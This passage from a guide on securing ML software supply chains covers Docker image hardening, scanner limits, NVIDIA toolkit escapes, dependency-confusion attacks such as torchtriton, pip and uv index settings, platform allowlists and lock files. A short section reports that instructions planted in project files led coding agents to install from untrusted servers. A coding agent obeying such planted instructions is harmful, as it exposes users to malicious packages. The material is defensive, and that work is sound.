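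### One Dockerfile before and after

A Dockerfile is the recipe from which a tool builds an image. This one is for a small model server and resembles what many tutorials suggest:

```dockerfile
FROM pytorch/pytorch:latest
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git curl build-essential
RUN pip install transformers litellm
COPY . /app
CMD ["python", "/app/serve.py"]
```

The first line selects the base image by a movable tag. The second adds a compiler and two download tools that stay in the finished image. The third installs the newest package versions available on the day of the build, and the fourth copies the whole project folder, perhaps including a file of access keys. No line sets a user, so the server runs as root unless the base image sets a different user.

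A hardened version builds in two stages:

```dockerfile
FROM registry.example.com/python-dev@sha256:<digest A> AS build
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/
RUN python -m pip install --only-binary=:all: --require-hashes \
    --target=/opt/packages -r /tmp/requirements.lock

FROM registry.example.com/python@sha256:<digest B>
COPY --from=build /opt/packages /opt/packages
COPY serve.py /app/serve.py
ENV PYTHONPATH=/opt/packages
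USER 10001
ENTRYPOINT ["python", "/app/serve.py"]
```

The first build stage has a shell and pip. It installs only wheels, so no package's build code runs, and it accepts only the versions and hashes in the lock file. The second stage starts from a bare Python image and copies in only the packages and one program file. Both base images need the same Python version, and the second also needs the C and C++ libraries that PyTorch calls. *ProdPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for checking projects before deployment, likewise calls for a staged build that keeps build tools out of the final image, and for running as a non-root user.

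The team makes the file system read-only when it starts the container:

```
docker run --gpus all --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --cap-drop ALL \
  registry.example.com/serve@sha256:<digest C>
```

`--tmpfs /tmp` provides a temporary folder that the server can write to, and `--cap-drop ALL` takes away special system privileges.

Anyone who rebuilt the first image while the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI would have installed one of them. The second Dockerfile would have kept installing the older version in the lock file. If somebody had updated the lock file that same morning, the startup hook in 1.82.8 would have stayed inactive, because Python ignores `.pth` files in folders that it finds through `PYTHONPATH`. But a server that used LiteLLM's forwarding module would still have run the malware in that module, and the malware could then have read the server's keys and sent them out. The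 hardened image would have stopped the malware from installing its background service, but preventing the theft requires limits on credentials and network access.

### Why machine learning images are harder to harden

The images Zhang and colleagues studied were 4.5 to 15.1 GB, and the slimmed versions were still 1.7 to 5.9 GB. Most of what remained was large compiled libraries for ML and GPU work, which a tool that deletes whole files must keep if the job uses any part of them. Sometimes much can be removed. NVIDIA's cuDNN took up about 1.55 GB, but in several containers the job mostly used one 155 KB file. Size also affects patching, because every rebuild means sending gigabytes to every machine. It may also limit the choice of scanner. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) compares several scanners and notes that OSV-Scanner cannot scan large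 containers.

Scanners and SBOM tools that work from package records miss libraries compiled into wheels. The wheel for Pillow, a common image-handling package, includes its own copies of libraries for reading JPEG and other formats. The operating system's package records do not list these copies, and Python's records list only Pillow. Updating the operating system's JPEG library also leaves them unchanged. A scanner called DAVS looks specifically for files installed outside the package managers. It detected 68% of vulnerabilities in real container images, more than standard tools, according to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026). CVE Binary Tool searches compiled files for known libraries such as OpenSSL, but it does not scan containers, so the team has to unpack the image first.

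Even libraries that do appear in the records can be confusing. The release notes for Databricks Runtime 19 ML list three versions of the GPU communication library NCCL, one among the runtime's own libraries and two as Python packages. PyTorch uses the CUDA libraries from PyPI rather than the runtime's copies, so patching only the runtime's copy of NCCL would leave the one PyTorch loads unpatched.

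Nightly and other pre-release builds of a framework can mislead vulnerability scanners, which compare version numbers. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06* gives the image's PyTorch version as 2.13.0a0 followed by the identifier of a particular source revision. This version counts as newer than any 2.12 release. If PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw in 2.12.1 after NVIDIA had taken its copy, a scanner would not flag the image even though its code lacked the fix. A scanner may also report a flaw that is already fixed in NVIDIA's copy, because the advisory names 2.13.0 as the first safe version and 2.13.0a0 counts as older. Pre-release builds can also bring in malicious code, as in 2022, when the fake `torchtriton` spread through PyTorch's nightly builds.

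NVIDIA's image also includes a file that makes pip keep the tested versions of its Python packages, so an ordinary `pip install` cannot replace them by accident. But to apply a security fix to one of these packages, the team has to edit the file and use a combination that NVIDIA has not fully tested.

Hardware and drivers also limit which runtime a team can use. Each CUDA version needs a recent enough host driver and supports only certain generations of GPU. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that the release dropped the older Volta GPUs from its CUDA 12.8 builds because newer versions of cuDNN no longer support them. Owners of those GPUs can still use the CUDA 12.6 build, but without the newest GPU libraries.

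### What vulnerability counts measure

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks up each version in a database of known flaws, most of which have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. The results depend heavily on the scanner. Kapelinski and colleagues ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on their Docker Hub images and found that all three agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct findings. One scanner alone reported 66.8%. Trivy also failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel copies competed for the same cache. The researchers recommend using at least two scanners with different databases.

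Recent flaw counts for hardened ML images come mainly from the companies that sell them. Chainguard's *pytorch* listed seven open flaws in its own PyTorch image in November 2026: five in Python, one in SQLite and one in Perl. Minimus' *pytorch* (2026) lists four flaws in its image, all in Python, although its package table shows six for the same Python package. It also lists 44 packages, compared with 245 in the public PyTorch image. Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth (2024) reported one critical and five high-severity flaws in the official PyTorch image in *Beyond Zero*, a talk published by Chainguard. Smyth (2025) promises a reduction of over 90% in another Chainguard presentation, *AI with Hardened Container Images*.

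| Image | Scanner and date | Counted by | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PyTorch 1.12 | Grype, 2022 study | Zhang and colleagues | 390, or 20 to 72 after slimming |
| TensorFlow Serving 2.4 | Grype, 2022 study | Zhang and colleagues | 887, or 8 after slimming |
| NVIDIA's BERT image (TensorFlow) | Grype, 2022 study | Zhang and colleagues | 2,611, or 897 after slimming |
| Official PyTorch runtime | Not named, 2024 | Fernandez and colleagues (seller) | 1 critical, 5 high |
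| Chainguard PyTorch | Not named, November 2026 | Chainguard (seller) | 7, of which 1 high |
| Minimus PyTorch | Not named, September 2026 | Minimus (seller) | 4, all medium |

The figures from Zhang and colleagues are old but independent, and they show how misleading a total can be. Across the 15 containers, slimming cut known flaws by 76%, from 19,977 to 4,713, but cut critical ones by only 21%, from 250 to 197. In the TensorFlow Serving image, 462 of the 887 findings concerned one package, `linux-libc-dev`, which contains files for compiling programs and isn't used to serve models. Deleting it roughly halves the count but makes the server hardly any safer.

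Slimming can also hide flaws from a scanner. Grype and Trivy rely on package records, which slimming tools may delete as unused files. The scanner then reports fewer flaws even if the faulty library remains. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by checking directly whether the files behind each flaw were still present. They also found few reported flaws in ML packages relative to their size, and suggest that researchers may have examined these packages less closely than general-purpose software.

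The number of scanner findings grows as an image ages. The US Defense Department's software programme keeps scanning its PyTorch images after release, and Platform One's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch* reports 33 new findings for a version past its end of life. wellmaintained's *Vulnerabilities* describes a project that builds on Docker's hardened images. Each week, the project scans every image's SBOM with Grype and uses VEX statements to remove known false alarms. It still has 12 findings, four of them high-severity, though these are not ML images.

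### Zero known flaws and malicious code

Even an accurate count of zero known vulnerabilities is weak evidence that an image contains no malicious code, because a scanner can only match package versions that somebody has already reported. A scan of an image containing LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:00 UTC on March 24, about eight minutes after that version was uploaded, would have missed the malware because nobody had reported it yet. A hijacked release can even lower the count, since new versions usually fix old flaws. A team that judges its runtime only by this count therefore has a reason to install new releases as early as possible, before anyone has had time to inspect them.

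Sellers of hardened images reply that they offer more than a low vulnerability count. Chainguard, for example, also sells access to Python libraries that it rebuilds from verified source and describes as "malware-resistant". Rebuilding from source should protect against attacks on the publishing step, such as the one on LiteLLM, but only for the packages Chainguard rebuilds. A team that starts from a hardened image and then installs LiteLLM from PyPI does not get this protection. Smaller images do give some protection, because an attacker can't reach the team through the maintainers of packages that the image leaves out.

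Chainguard also denies that it hides flaws. It says its low flaw counts come from fewer packages, nightly rebuilds and its advisories, which scanners don't have to accept. Customers can check this by comparing scans with and without the advisories.

### Patching the software beneath the image

GPU containers depend on the host's kernel, NVIDIA's driver and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program on the host that gives containers access to the GPU. The toolkit runs with high privileges, so a flaw in it can let code in a container take over the host. The image's SBOM normally lists none of this software, and rebuilding the image does not patch it.

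Researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. NVIDIA patched a serious one, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete, as iThome's *容器逃逸* reported the following February. A separate flaw allowed a specially made image to change a program on the host, according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. In July 2025 the security company Wiz published another, which affected all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in Nvidia's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) explains that a privileged process on the host inherited settings from the container image, so whoever wrote the image could influence that process. Running the model as an ordinary user would not have helped, because the weak point was outside the container. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud services that let strangers run their own images on shared GPUs. Wiz had earlier used similar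 flaws to reach customer data at the AI hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

The 2026 case shows why keeping the host up to date matters. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the public notice to July 1 and rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and 1.19.1 as fixed. Amazon's ready-made machine image for PyTorch still had 1.19.0 in April, according to AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.10 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260418* (2026). By late May it had 1.19.1, according to AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.11 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260523* (2026). Customers who switched to the May image had the fix five weeks before the flaw became public, while those who stayed on the April image were still exposed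 even if they had carefully hardened their containers.

Host patches can break images. When NVIDIA repaired its incomplete fix in February 2025, it stopped the toolkit from placing an image's copy of CUDA's compatibility libraries where programs look by default (GCVE, 2025). These libraries let programs built for a newer CUDA version run on an older driver, so an image that relied on them could stop working after the update. Teams should test each host update with their real images on a spare machine before installing it everywhere.

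Attackers have exploited flaws at this level. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on December 6, 2026 that an intruder had exploited NVIDIA driver flaws. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the attacker reached a container and that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, the software that separates customers' virtual machines. NHN Cloud has not named the flaws or confirmed that personal data leaked. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that five serious driver flaws became public on September 30, two months before the first recorded intrusion attempt, but nobody has established that the attacker used them. Old kernel flaws also remain dangerous. iThome reported in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw from 2022 and that Kaspersky had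 linked it to a supply-chain campaign.

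## Controlling where libraries come from and who may install them

A team that has hardened its image and patched its host still has to decide which libraries people may install. The options range from letting everyone install anything from PyPI to having the installer block any package that nobody on the team has approved.

### Four strengths of control

Open access to PyPI is free and causes no delays, but the team's only protection is PyPI's own quarantine, which took more than two and a half hours in the LiteLLM case.

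A team can run or rent a private package index, a server that holds the team's own packages and keeps a copy of each public package that somebody requests from PyPI. Users notice little difference, while the team gets a record of who installed what and can keep building when PyPI is down. The server can stop dependency confusion if it always prefers the team's own package to a public one with the same name. It does not stop lookalike packages or hijacked releases, because it fetches whatever people request. Its copies can also remain after PyPI quarantines a package, so somebody has to delete malicious versions by hand.

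A proxy with blocking rules does the same job but checks each package against them first. Anaconda, which sells a curated collection of Python packages, lets customers on its higher plans filter packages by licence, platform or the severity of their known flaws. Other products refuse very new versions or packages that a malware scanner has flagged. Most requests pass without delay, and maintaining the proxy means tuning the rules and granting exceptions. A new lookalike package can still get through if it has an acceptable licence and no reported flaws.

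A curated repository or an allowlist limits users to packages that someone has selected. On Microsoft Fabric, a data platform, administrators can block a workspace's access to PyPI. Users then have to upload wheels themselves or install from a private mirror of selected packages.

An allowlist takes more work to maintain as the dependency tree grows. Snowflake, a data platform that runs customers' Python code next to their data, requires administrators to list every dependency by name. The sample output for `numpy` in Snowflake's *Packages policies* has 30 entries, including Python.

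| Control | Delay | Upkeep | Attacks it stops | Attacks it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access to PyPI | None | None | Only what PyPI has already removed | All seven |
| Caching private index | Almost none | One server | Dependency confusion, if private names win | Lookalikes, invented names, hijacked releases, known flaws |
| Rule-based proxy | None for most packages, hours or days for exceptions | Rules and exceptions | Known flaws, reported malware, some hijacked releases | New malicious packages that break no rule |
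| Curated repository or allowlist | Hours or days for each new package | Review of every package and dependency | Lookalikes, invented names | Hijacked releases, if approval covers a name and not a version |

These controls cover build tools only if the team installs them through the same server. LiteLLM's pipeline got the malicious Trivy from another source, so even a strict Python index would not have kept it out.

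### How Birsan got into 35 companies

Dependency confusion became widely known in February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan published the results of an experiment. The experiment began with a file from one of PayPal's public projects. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts that the file listed the JavaScript packages the project needed, some of which were not on npm because PayPal kept them on a private server. Birsan wondered which package an installer would choose if someone published one on npm with the same name as a private one.

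A researcher uploaded packages under the names of companies' internal packages. The method worked with the standard installers for JavaScript, Python and Ruby, according to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*. Several machines inside Apple's network downloaded his code (AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack*). The other companies he reached included Microsoft, Netflix, Shopify and Tesla (CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*). The companies paid him more than $130,000 in rewards (Willison, 2021, *10th February 2021*).

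Birsan, quoted by Hasnain (2021) in *Dependency Confusion*, found several causes: developers' mistakes on their own machines, misconfigured build servers, and pipelines that were vulnerable throughout. He calls registering internal names "a nearly sure-fire method" of getting into large companies' networks. Private names leak easily, as PayPal's did, so a team should assume that attackers know them.

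### The torchtriton attack, step by step

PyTorch offers nightly builds, which are test versions for people who want the newest code. In December 2022 these builds depended on `torchtriton`, a package that PyTorch published only on its own index. PyTorch's account of the attack gives this sequence:

1. Somebody registered `torchtriton` on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under that name. Users began installing it on December 25.
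2. A user who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip received the genuine `torch`, which listed `torchtriton` as a dependency.
3. pip found `torchtriton` on both indexes and installed the one from PyPI.
4. When a program imported the package, a hidden binary collected the machine's environment variables, its password file, the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It skipped files of about 100 KB or more.
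5. The binary sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the kind of request that computers normally use to look up internet addresses.

PyTorch learned of the attack on the afternoon of December 30. It removed the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. Users of stable releases were safe. Nightly users had data stolen only if they imported the fake package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not check this, so it was still sensible to replace any exposed keys.

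PyTorch explained step 3 by writing that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes, but pip's documented rule is to install the highest version, whichever index it comes from, so listing the trusted index first does not help. Pip presumably installed the fake package because it had a higher version.

An allowlist of package names would not have blocked the fake, because `torchtriton` was the name of a genuine dependency. Registering placeholders on PyPI works for one name but is hard to maintain for hundreds. In a 2014 mailing list discussion, *some questions about PEP470*, one participant warned that extra indexes were unsafe for private packages without such placeholders, and called registering every name unrealistic.

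### Why pip still behaves this way

The public catalogue of flaws lists this behaviour as CVE-2018-20225, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Brabban notes in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* that pip's maintainers have declined to change it. In *Dependency notation including the index URL*, a discussion among packaging developers, one contributor argued that people who want control over what they install should not use "an un-curated repository on the open internet". On that view, pip's defaults are for casual users.

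*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) would let indexes declare that their packages of the same name belong to one project, so that an installer could refuse an undeclared clash. Python's developers have accepted it only provisionally, until PyPI and others implement it. NVIDIA employees later proposed common rules for ranking indexes (*PEP 766*). In January 2026, Ashutosh0x submitted code that would let pip stop at the first index with a match (*Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*, 2026). The highlights of pip 26.2 in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) don't include such an option.

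uv, a faster installer from the company Astral, has safer defaults. It searches indexes in order, stops at the first one that has the package, and tries PyPI last (Astral's *Package indexes*). Earlier versions had a gap: if uv failed to log in to the private index, it moved on to the next one. uv's developers fixed this, and uv now stops when an index rejects its credentials.

### Safe settings for pip and uv

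Brabban tested both installers with two harmless packages of the same name. Version 0.0.1, on a GitLab server, stood for the private package, and version 1.0.0, on PyPI, stood for the attacker's. pip installed the attacker's version whenever it searched PyPI, regardless of the order of the indexes. This included cases where the user forgot to name an index or an environment variable supplied the extra index. Even after a safe first installation, a later upgrade that used both indexes installed the attacker's version.

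pip installed the right package when GitLab was its only index. Public packages still worked, because GitLab fetches from PyPI any package it does not hold. uv was safe even with the option that makes pip unsafe, but not with its own `unsafe-best-match` setting, which imitates pip.

For pip, the safe configuration therefore has one index:

```ini
[global]
index-url = https://packages.example.com/simple/
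```

The team should put this setting in a configuration file, since people forget command-line options, and check that no other setting adds an extra index. The server also has to give private names priority, because if it merged the public and private versions into one list, pip would again choose the higher version number.

uv takes more care when a project uses a special index for PyTorch. This example has a private package, `acme-features`, and a company server that fetches other packages from PyPI:

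```toml
[project]
name = "trainer"
version = "0.1.0"
dependencies = ["acme-features", "torch"]

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "company"
url = "https://packages.example.com/simple/"
default = true

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "torch-nightly"
explicit = true
url = "https://download.pytorch.org/whl/nightly/cpu"

[tool.uv.sources]
torch = { index = "torch-nightly" }
```

`default = true` removes PyPI from uv's list. `explicit = true` restricts PyTorch's index to packages that the project has tied to it, in this case only `torch`.

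Suppose an attacker uploads a fake `acme-features` to PyPI, where the fake `torchtriton` from 2022 is still available. uv gets the genuine `acme-features` from the company server and `torch` from PyTorch's index. But nobody has assigned `torchtriton` to PyTorch's index, so uv skips that index and requests the package from the company server, which fetches the fake from PyPI. The setting that looks stricter would therefore not have prevented the 2022 attack.

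| Configuration | `acme-features` | `torchtriton` in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| pip with PyPI and two extra indexes | Fake | Fake |
| pip with the company server only | Genuine | Fake, unless the server holds PyTorch's copy |
| uv as above | Genuine | Fake |
| uv without `explicit = true` | Genuine | Genuine |

These results follow from the installers' documented rules, and Brabban's tests confirm the pattern for the private package. Removing the `explicit` line fixes the problem, but uv then gives priority to PyTorch's index for every package that index carries. A team could also list `torchtriton` as a direct dependency and tie it to PyTorch's index. The cleanest fix is probably to copy PyTorch's packages to the company server and use that server as the only index.

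A team can check its own setup by putting version 0.0.1 of Brabban's package on its private index, running its usual installation command and importing the package. The package then prints a message identifying which version pip or uv installed.

### The Databricks allowlist in operation

Databricks implements its third-party library control, DASF 53, through Unity Catalog, the part of its platform that manages permissions. Databricks' *Allowlist libraries and init scripts on compute with standard access mode* describes an allowlist that starts empty and nobody can switch off. Adding an entry requires the MANAGE ALLOWLIST privilege. Databricks advises customers to reserve this privilege for senior administrators and grant it to others only temporarily, because anyone who has it can approve any code.

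An administrator approves a Java library by entering its group, name and version, for example `com.example:parser:2.1.0`. Leaving out the version approves every future release, including a hijacked one. Leaving out the name as well approves everything the group publishes.

Administrators can also approve a folder, and the approval covers files added later. Databricks therefore recommends making such folders read-only. Omitting the trailing slash can approve more than intended, since `/Volumes/prod-libraries` also covers a folder called `/Volumes/prod-libraries-test`.

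The allowlist covers Java archives, packages from the Java repository Maven, and startup scripts (shell scripts that run when a cluster starts), but has no entry type for Python packages. Microsoft's *Libraries* likewise describes an allowlist requirement for Java and Scala libraries but not for packages from PyPI.

The allowlist also applies only in standard access mode, which lets several people share a cluster. That mode supports neither GPUs nor the machine learning runtime, according to Databricks' *Standard compute requirements and limitations*. Microsoft explains that the platform switches the cluster to dedicated mode when a user selects the ML runtime. A team therefore cannot use the allowlist on the same cluster as the ML runtime, which is Databricks' DASF 48 control.

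| Installation route | Does the allowlist apply? | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Java library, standard mode | Yes | Exact versions |
| Startup script, standard mode | Yes, but only to the script itself | Read-only storage for files the script uses |
| Startup script, dedicated mode | No | Limits on who may configure clusters |
| Python package attached to a cluster | No | Compute policies, network limits |
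| `%pip install` in a notebook | No | Network limits |

Startup scripts are a weak point even in standard mode. Microsoft notes that an approved script can call other files that need no separate approval, so anyone who can change those files can change what the script does. Databricks' *What are init scripts?* advises against using startup scripts to install libraries and recommends compute policies, which set rules for new clusters.

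Notebooks are the most important installation route for AI work. `%pip install` accepts packages from PyPI, a Git repository or an uploaded file. Administrators can set a default private index, but users can override it by entering another index address in a notebook (Databricks' *Configure default Python package repositories*). Microsoft's example for private packages adds PyPI as an extra index. The example pins the version, but an attacker could publish a package with the same name and version on PyPI, and pip might install that copy.

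Closing this route requires network limits. On Databricks' serverless machines, which the company manages itself, Enterprise customers can block all outbound connections except those on a list, and can try the policy in a dry run first (Databricks' *What is serverless egress control?*). Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to block particular destinations, such as PyPI, in a preview feature that Microsoft (2026) describes. Users can then install from a folder of approved wheels:

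```
%pip install --no-index --find-links=/Volumes/main/approved/wheels scikit-learn
```

These policies do not cover ordinary GPU clusters, so a team that uses them needs a firewall in its own cloud network.

### How Snowflake's policy compares

Snowflake's packages policy is more useful for Python because it covers Python packages and all their dependencies. Snowflake checks the policy when someone creates a function and each time it runs. An administrator can therefore block a malicious version and stop existing functions that use it. A separate list blocks packages in new functions only, which helps a team phase out a library without breaking existing functions.

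Snowflake's defaults are looser than Databricks'. The allowlist permits everything until an administrator changes it, and every user can install from Snowflake's shared PyPI repository unless an administrator withdraws that right (Snowflake's *Using third-party packages*). Version rules also need care, because Snowflake's example for allowing versions above 1.0 and below 1.5 blocks versions above 1.5 but not 1.5 itself.

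A customer can connect its own package index instead, but the policy then no longer applies. The rules come from the product that runs the index, such as Nexus or JFrog, according to Snowflake's *Integrate customer-hosted Python artifact repositories*. Snowflake's *Using artifact repositories* says that a notebook using a chosen repository can install packages only from that repository. On Databricks, a team would need to restrict network access to get the same effect.

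When a customer uses their own package index, Snowflake can also keep a copy of each package that a function uses. The function then keeps working if the index goes down or removes a version. However, deleting a malicious version from the index does not remove it from existing functions that use the copy. Snowflake provides a query that finds every function using a given package, though the account-wide records it searches can be up to two hours old.

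### Reviewing a requested package

An allowlist needs somebody to decide on new entries, and people are more likely to respect it if the answers come quickly. Databricks recommends a formal approval process and tests outside production, but leaves the details to customers. A team could use this procedure:

1. The requester gives the package name, the purpose and a link to the project's official website. The reviewer takes the exact name from that website, and not from a chatbot or an old requirements file.
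2. The reviewer looks for an approved package, or a module in Python's standard library, that already does the job.
3. In a temporary container without credentials, the reviewer resolves the full dependency tree from wheels and lists every package that is new to the team.
4. For each new package, the reviewer checks the publisher, the project's age and release history, known flaws, the licence and any startup hooks. An unexplained startup hook or a dependency with no obvious purpose is a reason to refuse.
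5. The reviewer approves exact versions from a named source, and records who asked for the package and when to review it again.

One working day is a reasonable limit for reviewing most requests, and three days for a package with many new dependencies. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to a deputy and never be approved by default. In the meantime, the researcher can try the package on a machine without access keys or private data.

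This procedure could have caught `mailreader`, the malicious package with a working mail parser. The project was new, and Python's standard library can already read email, so a reviewer could have refused it with little downside.

The review workload is manageable for a company but heavy for a small laboratory. If twenty researchers each request one package a month, and each package brings three unfamiliar dependencies, the laboratory has 80 packages to review. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 13 hours a month. A laboratory that cannot spare the time may do better with a rule-based proxy than with an allowlist that nobody maintains.

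### Workarounds and coding agents

Good measurements of how often researchers evade slow approval are hard to find, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Some of Birsan's successes came from developers' own machines, where company rules are harder to enforce. The platforms' documentation also describes features that make evasion easy, such as installing from a Git address, naming another index on the command line or uploading a wheel. Copying a library's source code into the project folder may be the worst workaround, because tools that rely on package records won't detect the copy.

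Slow approval can also keep people on less safe tools. A commenter on an InfoQ article (2026) preferred pip to uv partly because clients' systems already include pip, and the commenter did not want to ask clients to install anything else. This is one person's view, but it shows how people can pass up a safer default to avoid having to ask for it.

A team can measure its use of unapproved packages by comparing the packages in its running environments with the approved list. Frequent refusals of the same package are a sign that the list is missing something people need.

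Coding agents add to the problem because they can run several installation commands before the user notices. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, instructions in a project's files usually made agents install from untrusted servers. Chatbots can also give unsafe advice. When Brabban asked ChatGPT how to use a private package index safely, its answer included the `--extra-index-url` option without mentioning the risk.

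Telling an agent to use only approved packages is a weak control, since a project's files may contain the opposite instruction. Setting a default index in pip's configuration is not much stronger, because the agent can override it on the command line. It is safer to run the agent where it can reach only the approved index, and to require a person to approve any new dependency. The index's error message can link to a package request form, which the agent can fill in for the reviewer.

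### The case against curation

A curated repository concentrates trust in its supplier. According to Anaconda, Snowflake chooses the packages for its curated collection, Anaconda builds and publishes them, and Snowflake tests them before release. An intruder in Anaconda's build system could reach every Snowflake customer who uses the collection. The Trivy attack showed that attackers can get in through a security supplier. Installers raise a similar worry. Another InfoQ commenter warned against relying too heavily on uv "now that OpenAI bought Astral".

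The reply is that open access does not really spread the risk. If a runtime contains packages from 200 publishers, an attacker needs to take over only one of them. A single supplier is a more attractive target, but a team can question it, hold it to a contract and check its work. This argument is convincing only if the supplier inspects or rebuilds the packages, because one that merely copies files from PyPI only adds a point of failure. The team should also keep its own copies of approved packages so it can continue without the supplier.

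The complaint about delay is harder to answer, because AI researchers often want a library in the week of its release and a curated collection may not have it for months. Snowflake itself has moved away from curation as the default. On June 26, 2026, it began switching the default package source from Anaconda to PyPI for new accounts and for functions that use Python 3.14 or later in existing accounts (Snowflake's *Default package source changes for Snowpark Python*). Administrators can switch back, but many will probably keep the default.

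The usual compromise is to apply different rules to different environments. Researchers try new libraries through a rule-based proxy on machines without valuable credentials, while production systems and important training runs install only from the curated repository. But realistic experiments soon need private data and large GPU clusters, and people will be tempted to copy access keys to the experimental machines. The library should go through review before that happens. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with somebody on call who can approve them within hours, because otherwise the curated systems will be the last to receive them.

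## Locking versions and deciding when to update

Approving a package and its source does not determine which version people receive. A lock file keeps an environment on versions the team has chosen, and a cooldown makes the team wait before moving to newer ones. Both can delay security fixes, which is the main argument against them.

### What a lock file records

A project usually states its requirements loosely, for instance "SymPy 1.13 or later", and leaves pip to work out the rest on the day. A lock file records the complete result: the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and a hash for each file. This is the entry for mpmath, which PyTorch brings in through SymPy, in the standard format `pylock.toml`:

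```toml
[[packages]]
name = "mpmath"
version = "1.3.0"

[[packages.wheels]]
name = "mpmath-1.3.0-py3-none-any.whl"
url = "https://packages.example.com/mpmath-1.3.0-py3-none-any.whl"
hashes = { sha256 = "<64 hexadecimal digits>" }
```

The last line holds the output of SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one byte of the wheel changes the whole output, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same output.

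To install from this entry, the installer downloads the wheel, calculates its SHA-256 hash and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, the installer stops before unpacking the wheel, so none of its code runs. pip can also read hashes from an ordinary requirements file. If any package in the file has a hash, pip requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including dependencies. This can be annoying, but a single unlisted dependency could let malicious code in.

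PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it lists versions without hashes. Many teams save this output and call it a lock file.

Another common shortcut is to lock only the packages that the team asked for. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) describes a simulation of past installations from npm, the JavaScript index. Fixing the versions of direct dependencies alone increased the risk of receiving a malicious update in larger dependency graphs. This happened because of how npm chooses versions. The increase may not occur in Python, where an environment holds only one version of each package. But transitive dependencies could still change, and many of LiteLLM's victims received it as a transitive dependency.

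A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since it was locked. If somebody refreshes the lock file while the newest release is malicious, the lock file records the malware's hash, and every later installation from it includes the malware. Reviewers should read changes to a lock file as carefully as changes to code. They should question a new hash under an unchanged version number, since it means the release has gained a file or the file now comes from somewhere else.

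### Why a version number alone is weaker

One version of a package can consist of dozens of files, including a source distribution and wheels for different operating systems, processors and Python versions. PyPI does not let publishers replace a file under the same name, but until recently they could add files to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version from two years ago. pip chooses a wheel for the user's exact platform over any other file, so many people who had pinned the old version would have received the new file unless they installed from a lock file.

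PyPI closed most of this gap in July 2026. It now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Python's developers first discussed the idea in January 2024, but it stalled because some projects add wheels for new Python versions to existing releases. The attacks on LiteLLM and `telnyx` revived it.

The developers then measured how many projects the limit would inconvenience. A database query in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects that, in roughly the past year, had added a file at least 14 days after a release. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 that late. Attendees at a packaging summit in 2026 thought it acceptable to make such projects publish a new version instead, and the change went live on July 8. Maintainers in the same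 discussion reported that it broke their release tests on TestPyPI, the practice index.

PyPI knows of no attack that used the gap. It tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because no standard defines a closed release and installers cannot check whether a release is closed. The limit leaves releases open for the first 14 days and does not prevent dependency confusion, in which a file with the right name and version comes from the wrong index. Only a hash would reveal that the file came from the wrong index.

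### Lock files in pip and uv

uv writes its own format, `uv.lock`, and checks the hashes in it by default. On build servers, teams should install with `uv sync --locked`, which stops if the lock file no longer matches the project's requirements. Without that option, uv quietly updates the lock file, and the build may then include versions that nobody has reviewed.

`pylock.toml` is meant to work with any installer. InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* reports that pip added support for installing from it in April 2026, with `pip install -r pylock.toml`. `pip lock` creates the file. Willison (2026) ran it on two of his own packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a 519-line file covering both and all their dependencies.

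pip's developers call this support experimental and may change or remove it without notice. `pip lock` also guarantees a valid result only for the Python version and platform on which it ran. For a production system that has to use pip, the older tool `pip-compile` with its `--generate-hashes` option is probably the safer choice for now.

### Separate builds for CPUs and GPUs

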